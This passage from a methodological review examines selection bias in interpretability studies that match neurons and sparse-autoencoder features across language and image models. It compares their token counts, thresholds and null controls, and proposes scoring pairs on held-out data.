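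The actual bias is probably far below 0.8 points, because that ceiling applies to neurons without a counterpart. A neuron near the threshold has a partner that scores about 0.6 or more, with a standard error of about 0.003 for 50,000 independent inputs. Even if a second candidate were equally good and had independent errors, selection would add only 0.0016 to the score, or 0.07 points to the match rate. The rotated baseline is also a maximum found on the same tokens, so subtracting it lowers the excess slightly.

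The same calculation gives a rough bound for GPT-2 medium. In the smaller model, a bias of 0.01 changes the number of universal neurons by about 8%. If higher scores become rarer at the same relative rate in GPT-2 medium, a bias of 0.004 would add about 40 neurons to the 1,253. That is about the difference between the 1.23% Gurnee and colleagues report and the 1.27% calculated from their count.

Selection is also a poor explanation for the growth in the match rate during training. At the 0.5 threshold, the rate rises by almost one percentage point between 100,000 and 300,000 steps. The search and the numbers of candidates and tokens stay the same, so the bias should be similar at both steps and mostly cancel in the difference.

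The two studies report different match rates for GPT-2 small, apparently for the same five models. At a threshold of 0.5, Gurnee and colleagues found a rate of 4.16%, and Nandan and colleagues found 5.71%. The smaller token sample does not explain the difference, because selection would have to add about 0.035 to scores near the threshold, and it can add at most 0.019. Stopping at three quarters of training does not explain it either, because the match rate was still rising.

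The two papers also average and threshold in different orders. Gurnee and colleagues average a neuron's excess over four other models and then apply the threshold. Nandan and colleagues apply it to each pair of models and then average the rates. Suppose a neuron has an excess of 0.70, 0.55, 0.45 and 0.20 with the four models. Its average is 0.475, so it fails under the first method, but it passes in two of the four comparisons and counts as half a match under the second. The first method can also give the higher count, but when low scores outnumber high ones, thresholding each pair usually gives the higher rate. Measuring how much of the gap this explains would require the scores of individual neurons.

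### Persistence across checkpoints

Nandan and colleagues also measure persistence, the probability that a neuron above the universality threshold at one checkpoint is above it at a later one. Persistence exceeds 80% overall and 90% in layers 10 and 11. It would be about 6% if a neuron's status at the two checkpoints were unrelated.

They describe a single set of 5 million tokens for all the checkpoints. Reusing it can inflate persistence, because a neuron that passes at 100,000 steps thanks to favourable tokens will keep some of that advantage at 200,000. Using fresh tokens at each checkpoint would remove this advantage.

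The effect is small for frequently active neurons. If the true scores did not change between two checkpoints, each checkpoint was scored on its own tokens, and the standard error was 0.003, about 1.3% of the universal neurons would drop below the threshold through sampling error alone. Reusing the tokens can prevent at most this loss, so it can raise persistence by little more than one percentage point.

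Scores are less precise for rarely active neurons. A neuron whose variance comes from ten tokens per million has only about 50 informative tokens in this sample, so the standard error of its score is about 0.06. If these neurons' true scores were distributed like those of other neurons, about a quarter of those above the threshold would fall below it on fresh tokens even if the network had not changed. Persistence figures for these neurons need separate tokens or a breakdown by firing frequency.

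The threshold affects comparisons between layers. A layer whose universal neurons mostly have an excess of 0.8 will show higher persistence than one where most have 0.55, even if scores in both drift by the same amount. The lower persistence in the middle layers may therefore partly reflect scores closer to the threshold. A neuron also counts as persistent if it changes partners, so persistence does not show that a particular match lasted.

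### A rule with no minimum similarity

*Rosetta Neurons* correlated every channel of an image generator with every channel of an image-analysing network over all positions in 1,600 generated images, and kept a pair if each channel was among the other's five nearest neighbours. The paper describes no null control and no separate images for scoring the pairs' correlations.

The paper enlarges the smaller activation map to the size of the larger one, which adds positions but no information, so the number of images is the safer count of independent inputs. The paper does not state the number of channels, but with 10,000 candidates and 1,600 independent inputs, the best unrelated candidate would have a correlation of about 0.10. Sampling error could not easily produce a strong correlation between two channels.

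The selection rule, however, doesn't require a strong correlation, and it discards few noisy matches if the noise is independent, although the researchers argue that it removes them. If the correlations between two networks of *N* units each were independent noise, about 3.8*N* pairs would meet the top-five rule, and at least 97% of units would have a partner. By comparison, *N*/2 pairs would be mutual best matches. The procedure then keeps only generator channels with a partner in every analysing network, but with five networks more than 80% of the channels would still pass by chance.

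The researchers typically found about 50 visual concepts after grouping similar channels. This number cannot be compared with the chance calculation, because the grouping may merge many channels and real networks have correlated noise. The permuted controls of Dravid and colleagues showed that mutual matching can return far fewer pairs than it would with independent noise. Running the whole procedure with the images permuted in one network would show how many concepts sampling error alone produces.

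In a further experiment, the researchers took 5,000 new images, all real photographs, and searched for the generator input that best reproduced each one. Also requiring the matched channels to respond alike improved the average accuracy of the reconstructions from 13.99 to 15.42 decibels on a standard scale of pixel error. This improvement cannot come from sampling error in the 1,600 generated images. However, unlike Karl Li, who tested permuted pairs, the researchers did not try mismatched channels, so it is unclear how much of the gain depends on the right pairing.

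In one of their own examples, a generator channel and its partner both respond where a dog's tongue would normally be, even in a picture where no tongue is visible. The researchers suggest that the channels may have learned the surroundings in which tongues usually appear. The correlation is real and would persist on held-out images, but "tongue" would be the wrong name for what the two channels share.

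### Features scored on the tokens that paired them

SAE features fire more rarely than most neurons, so a large number of tokens alone protects less against inflated correlations. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) compared SAEs trained on two one-layer transformers with different seeds. For each of 4,096 features in one SAE, they found the most correlated feature in the other. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 when they matched the transformers' neurons the same way.

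The paper describes this comparison as using a fixed set of data points, but it doesn't give the set's size or mention a separate set for scoring. The size matters little for features that fire often, because the best of 4,096 unrelated candidates would score 0.1 with about 1,300 independent inputs and would reach 0.72 only with about 19. For rare features, a reader needs to know how many times each one fired.

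The neurons are a useful comparison but not a null control, because each feature had 4,096 candidates and each neuron only 512. If incidental similarities had a spread of 0.05, the best unrelated candidate would score about 0.18 among 4,096 and 0.15 among 512. The larger search could then explain about 0.03 of the 0.26 difference between the medians.

Bricken and colleagues also compared the paired features' logit weights, which do not depend on the tokens. These weights describe how strongly a feature raises or lowers the probability of each possible next token. Agreement was often poor. Two features for Arabic script had an activation correlation of 0.91 but a logit-weight correlation of 0.23. Another pair, which fires on an abbreviation for a scientific journal, had an activation correlation of 0.98 but a negative logit-weight correlation. Both features in that pair strongly promote the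 full stop that comes next, and the disagreement concerns tokens that were implausible anyway.

They therefore multiplied each activation by the logit weight of the token that followed, and correlated the products. This measure agreed well with activation similarity. But some of that agreement comes from how the measure is calculated. A feature's product is zero wherever the feature is inactive, so two features that are active on the same tokens already share most of the pattern in their products.

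Wang and colleagues state their token count and include a control, but they chose and scored pairs on the same million tokens. The first version of their paper, from October 2024, had no random-SAE baseline. They added one for the 2025 conference version and also changed the source of the text.

| Result | First version | Conference version |
|---|---|---|
| Text | OpenWebText | SlimPajama |
| Average score, transformer to Mamba | 0.74 | 0.681 |
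| Average score, transformer to another seed | 0.76 | 0.725 |
| Average score, two SAEs on one transformer | 0.81 | 0.806 |
| Transformer features matched in Mamba above 0.95 | over 30% | over 25% |
| Random-SAE baseline | none | average almost certainly below 0.196 |

Selection inflation should be about as large in both versions, because each searches for pairs on a million tokens and scores them on those same tokens. The lower averages therefore do not measure this inflation.

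The baseline is much more informative than the ceiling in the earlier table. With a million independent, normally distributed inputs, the best unrelated candidate would score only 0.005, but a random SAE with the same number of features and the same sparsity scored almost 0.2. Dependence between tokens, chance overlaps between rare features, and real incidental similarity could all contribute to the difference. Wang and colleagues note in the first version that activations within a document are highly correlated, so they shuffled the data when training the SAEs, but shuffling doesn't create more independent inputs for matching.

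They also asked GPT-4o to judge whether features respond to one coherent thing, and most features with match scores below about 0.2 did not. This result agrees with the baseline, and both are reasons to treat a score in that range as weak evidence of a match.

Over 55% of features scored above 0.7 and over 25% above 0.95. If the scores between those thresholds are spread evenly, raising the threshold by 0.01 lowers the match rate by roughly 1.2 percentage points. Some of the matches above 0.95 may be accidental. Wang and colleagues found that features with scores near 1 are usually simple and respond to a single token. A feature for a common word such as "in" fires thousands of times in a million tokens, so its score is estimated precisely. But a feature that fires only once correlates perfectly with any candidate that fires only on the same token, which can happen by chance among 589,824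 candidates. The main text does not break the scores down by number of firings, so the share of such accidental matches above 0.95 is unknown.

Their comparison between architectures is less affected by selection bias. For each transformer feature, they subtract its best score in another transformer from its best score in Mamba. More than 60% of the differences are smaller than 0.05. Both scores come from a search on the same tokens, so much of the bias cancels. Mamba has twice as many candidate features, but doubling the candidates raises the best score expected by chance by only about 3%.

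### Pairs chosen on few tokens and scored by weights

Lan and colleagues used by far the fewest tokens of these studies, but their main scores are less circular than most. They chose each feature's partner by activation correlation on 30,000 tokens for Pythia models, 22,500 for Gemma and 10,000 for Llama. They then scored the pairs by comparing the features' decoder directions, which depend only on the trained weights.

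They used two measures that allow for different coordinate systems in the two models. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) computes the distance between every two features within one SAE, does the same for their partners in the other, and correlates the two sets of distances. Singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) keeps the main directions of variation in each SAE and finds the linear combinations that correlate most strongly across the paired features.

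Sampling error in the activations should not favour pairs that score well on these measures. It mostly produces wrong partners, which should lower the scores. There may be many wrong partners, because only 16 of the 32,768 features in each Pythia SAE fire on a given token, so an average feature fires about 15 times in 30,000 tokens. Lan and colleagues repeated the Pythia comparison with 90,000 tokens and found similar results, except at one layer, where matching errors may have affected the result.

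SVCCA has its own selection step, since it looks for the best linear combinations of features and scores them on the same features. The researchers' control, which shuffled the pairs within each group of features, shows how much this adds to the score. The shuffled pairs scored 0.05 on average for 228 features related to time, and 0.15 for 24 features related to emotions, because a small group is easier to fit by chance. The real pairs scored 0.59 for time and 0.83 for emotions. The comparison is fair because the shuffled pairs went through the same fitting, but the 0.83 is still a biased measure of similarity.

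The larger problem is which pairs they kept. Typically, about 20% remained after the punctuation and keyword filters and another filter that removed features with shared partners. One comparison of Gemma layers then reached an SVCCA score of 0.70, against 0.009 for random pairings, but that score describes only the features left after filtering. The researchers say they removed the punctuation pairs partly because these lowered the scores, which is a form of tuning. In a test on two SAEs for a small story model, removing pairs for full stops and padding raised the score from 0.73 to 0.94, while removing pairs for seven randomly chosen tokens left it at 0.73. This shows that the excluded pairs were different, but it doesn't show that a summary should omit them.

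The average activation correlation of 0.66 reported for the two Llama models is fully circular. It covers only the 7% of pairs that remained after filtering, and the same 10,000 tokens, from 100 short samples, were used to select the pairs, help filter them, and compute their correlations. Because the sample is so small and so many features are rare, 0.66 should not be treated as an estimate of similarity on new text.

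A low match rate between SAEs can also come from too little training data. Lan and colleagues kept 2% to 4% of pairs for their own SAEs, trained on 100 million tokens, and 20% to 30% for public SAEs, some of which were trained on about 8 billion. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on different amounts of data and matched their features one-to-one by weights with those of an SAE trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, the share of strictly matched features rose from 2% with 5 million training tokens to 29% with 50 million.

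Selection on matching tokens cannot explain this increase, because the matching used no tokens. The best match among 16,384 random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would have a cosine similarity of only about 0.08, so a strict cut-off would exclude it. Ghosh and colleagues also found that SAEs trained on 5 million tokens often reconstructed the network's activations nearly as well as the reference did. Good reconstruction therefore does not guarantee reproducible features, so readers need to know how many tokens were used to train the SAEs as well as how many were used to match them.

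### The answers side by side

| Study | What chose the pairs | What scored them | Inputs for matching | Candidates per unit | Cut-off | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gurnee and colleagues | Activations, row maximum | Same tokens | 100 million tokens | 98,304 in GPT-2 medium | Excess of 0.5 | Rotated layers |
| Nandan and colleagues | Activations, row maximum | Same tokens | 5 million tokens | 36,864 | Excess of 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 | Rotated layers |
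| *Rosetta Neurons* | Activations, mutual top five | No separate scoring images described | 1,600 images | Not stated | Rank only | None described |
| Bricken and colleagues | Activations, row maximum | No separate scoring data described | Not stated with the result | 4,096 | None, reports the median | Neurons, for comparison |
| Wang and colleagues | Activations, row maximum | Same tokens | 1 million tokens | 589,824 | Several, including 0.7 and 0.95 | Random SAE |
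| Lan and colleagues | Activations, row maximum, then filters | Mainly decoder weights | 10,000 to 30,000 tokens in the main comparisons | Mostly 16,384 or 32,768 | Correlation of 0.1, plus keywords | Random pairings, randomised model |

None of these six studies chose pairs by activations and then reported the match rate for those same pairs on both the selection data and held-out data. Two studies from 2026 come close. Delisle and Tan report rates for both selection and test articles, and Karl Li repeats the scoring on new images. Both studies chose their pairs by weights, so the small differences they found don't measure how much an activation search inflates the match rate.

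The GPT-2 small comparison would be a practical place to measure it, because the models and the text are public. For one pair of models, a researcher would need two correlation tables of about 5.4 GB each, one for each half of the documents.
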